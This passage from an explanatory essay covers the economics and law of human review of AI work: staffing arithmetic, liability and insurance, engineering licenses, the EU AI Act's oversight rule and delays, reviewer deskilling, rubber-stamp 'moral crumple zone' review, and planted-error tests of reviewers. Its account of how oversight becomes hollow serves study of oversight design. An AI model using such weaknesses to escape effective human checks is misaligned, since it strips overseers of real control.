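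But keeping people in charge may not take many of them. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who each settle one claim an hour, and AI takes over their work. If a person reviews every claim and each review takes 12 minutes, the insurer needs 20 reviewers for the same number of claims. If people review only the 10% that AI flags, it needs two, and it would have to handle 50 times as many claims to employ 100 people again. The amount of software in use has grown by more than that over its history, but the number of insurance claims depends on how often people have accidents. Deciding what AI should do could employ more people than checking what it did, especially if cheaper work leads companies to attempt more.

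It also matters whether people remain better at the difficult cases. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models firms in which workers do routine tasks and pass the exceptions to experts. If AI has about as much knowledge as the workers, people move from routine work toward handling exceptions, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But AI with as much knowledge as the experts can also answer the difficult questions, and some experts move back into routine work. In the model, a country that limits AI to advising, rather than letting it work on its own, produces less, although its least knowledgeable workers tend to benefit.

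Narayanan relies on more than competition. In the keynote, Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", even if the AI is aligned, and says preventing it will take policy and politics. On that point, Narayanan is closer to Kulveit and colleagues than the crane analogy suggests.

### Liability, insurance and licenses

Liability makes a firm count losses that would otherwise fall on others. If the insurer had to pay the full $55,000 for each mistake, it would keep reviewing claims until the error rate fell to 0.12%. But the courts would have to identify the mistake and the company responsible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes whether AI developers or their customers should be accountable as an open question. If each can blame the other, neither has much reason to pay for review.

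A firm can't lose more than it owns, so a company with $10 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 billion accident than a $10 million one. Either would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance helps because an insurer that can cover larger losses can charge more for riskier behavior. Insurers can also learn from failures that are too rare for one firm to notice. A firm that makes 1,000 decisions a year at a 0.01% error rate sees about one mistake a decade, but an insurer with 1,000 such clients sees about 100 a year.

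Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to start competing on their ability to guarantee results, selling insured outcomes instead of software. This would reward good verification, whether or not humans do it. An insurer will require a human reviewer only while the reviewer saves more in claims than the review costs. An uninsured firm that bears the whole loss follows the same rule.

Under professional licensing, an engineer who approves an unsafe design can lose the right to practice, and so may refuse to sign even when the employer wants to save money. If the law requires the signature, that refusal can stop the project. But one engineer might be able to sign a thousand AI designs a year without studying any of them. American licensing boards generally forbid engineers to approve plans they didn't supervise. That rule could protect real review if boards enforced it for AI designs.

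### The European Union's oversight rule

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and education. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the rule as amended in July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

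Article 14 requires oversight to match the risk and the system's autonomy, so a company could often comply by monitoring the system and stepping in when something goes wrong, without having a person approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face on a camera, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive that requirement for police, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under the law, although a false match can do especially serious harm in those areas.

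The duty is not yet in force. The rules for most high-risk uses will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the organizations writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. Only one of those standards had appeared by October. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

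Once the mandate applies, the firm will also have to count the cost of breaking the law. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if AI causes harm, it will matter how closely the people in charge followed their instructions. Oversight can therefore be worth paying for even when reviewers catch too few errors to cover their wages. But a company that pays only to avoid a fine has reason to buy the cheapest oversight that regulators will accept.

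### Where will the next reviewers learn?

Senior lawyers usually know what a bad contract looks like because they spent years reading and drafting contracts. If AI does that work, today's lawyers can review it, but their successors may not learn how. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, experience grows through a combination of education and practice, and it fades without them. In the long run, if education stays the same:

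experience is proportional to (real practice + quality of simulation × simulated practice)^(1 − γ)

Here *γ* measures how much of the skill people can learn from theory. If *γ* is 0.3 and AI takes over 90% of the practice, experience eventually falls to about 20% of its old level. If trainees replace all the lost hours with simulations that are half as useful as real work, experience falls only to about 66%.

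Early evidence suggests the problem is real. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people randomly assigned to use AI learned less of the skill they needed to advance. Experienced people may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found a growth 28% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22% of the time afterward. The study compared different patients at different times, so AI may not explain the whole decline. If reviewers' skills do fade, they would catch fewer of AI's mistakes.

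A firm has little reason to solve this problem alone, because other firms can hire away the people it trains. Afrouzi and colleagues find that, as a result, economies with the same technology can end up in one of two lasting conditions. In one, AI helps managers create new tasks, and beginners learn from them. In the other, firms automate so much entry-level work that learning stops, and cheaper AI makes matters worse. They recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing the creation of new ones at the same rate. A general tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage firms from using AI to create new tasks.

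Aviation shows that training can continue after machines take over most of the routine work. Airline pilots regularly practice emergencies in simulators, and airlines pay for this because regulators require it. The firm's rule would also have to include the cost of keeping reviewers competent. If the insurer spent $50,000 a year training a reviewer who checks 5,000 claims, each review would cost another $10, and the error rate below which review costs more than it saves would rise from 1.3% to 1.7%.

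Reviewers might not need all the skills of the people who once did the work, just as a restaurant critic needn't be able to run a kitchen. But each time they correct AI, they may produce an example that helps train it to work without them, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". Reviewers could still be essential for years while this happens, as sailing ships were when they carried coal for the steamers that were replacing them.

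### When affordable review doesn't work

A review in which someone clicks "approve" after five seconds might cost only 50 cents. If it catches one in every thousand errors, it is worth 10 cents at the 2% error rate, so under the firm's rule it should be dropped. But the firm may keep it anyway if the reviewer takes the blame when something goes wrong, since shifting the blame can make the review pay for itself without making anyone safer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

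An effective reviewer needs enough time, skill and information to find errors, and enough authority to act on them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists similar abilities among those the EU expects of overseers, including deciding when not to use AI's output. An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button and that someone has attended a training course, but it takes an experiment to find out whether that person would notice a mistake and press the button.

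Airports already run such experiments by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff examine. This measures how many weapons each person catches, and it keeps staff alert by showing them weapons more often than passengers carry them. A firm could plant errors in AI's work in the same way. If the insurer planted 100 errors and its reviewers found 20, it would learn that a review at the 2% error rate is worth $20, not the $60 it had assumed. It could then give reviewers more time or better tools, but it might instead stop paying for review.

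The law can ban rushed review, which is the cheapest kind. In the 1980s, some American laboratories paid people to rush through cervical smears. Most of these slides are normal, but a missed cancer can be fatal. A 1988 federal law led to a limit of 100 slides per person per day and a requirement to recheck at least 10% of the slides that appear normal. A similar limit on how much AI work a person can review would make human review slower and more expensive, giving companies even more reason to want the review requirement repealed.
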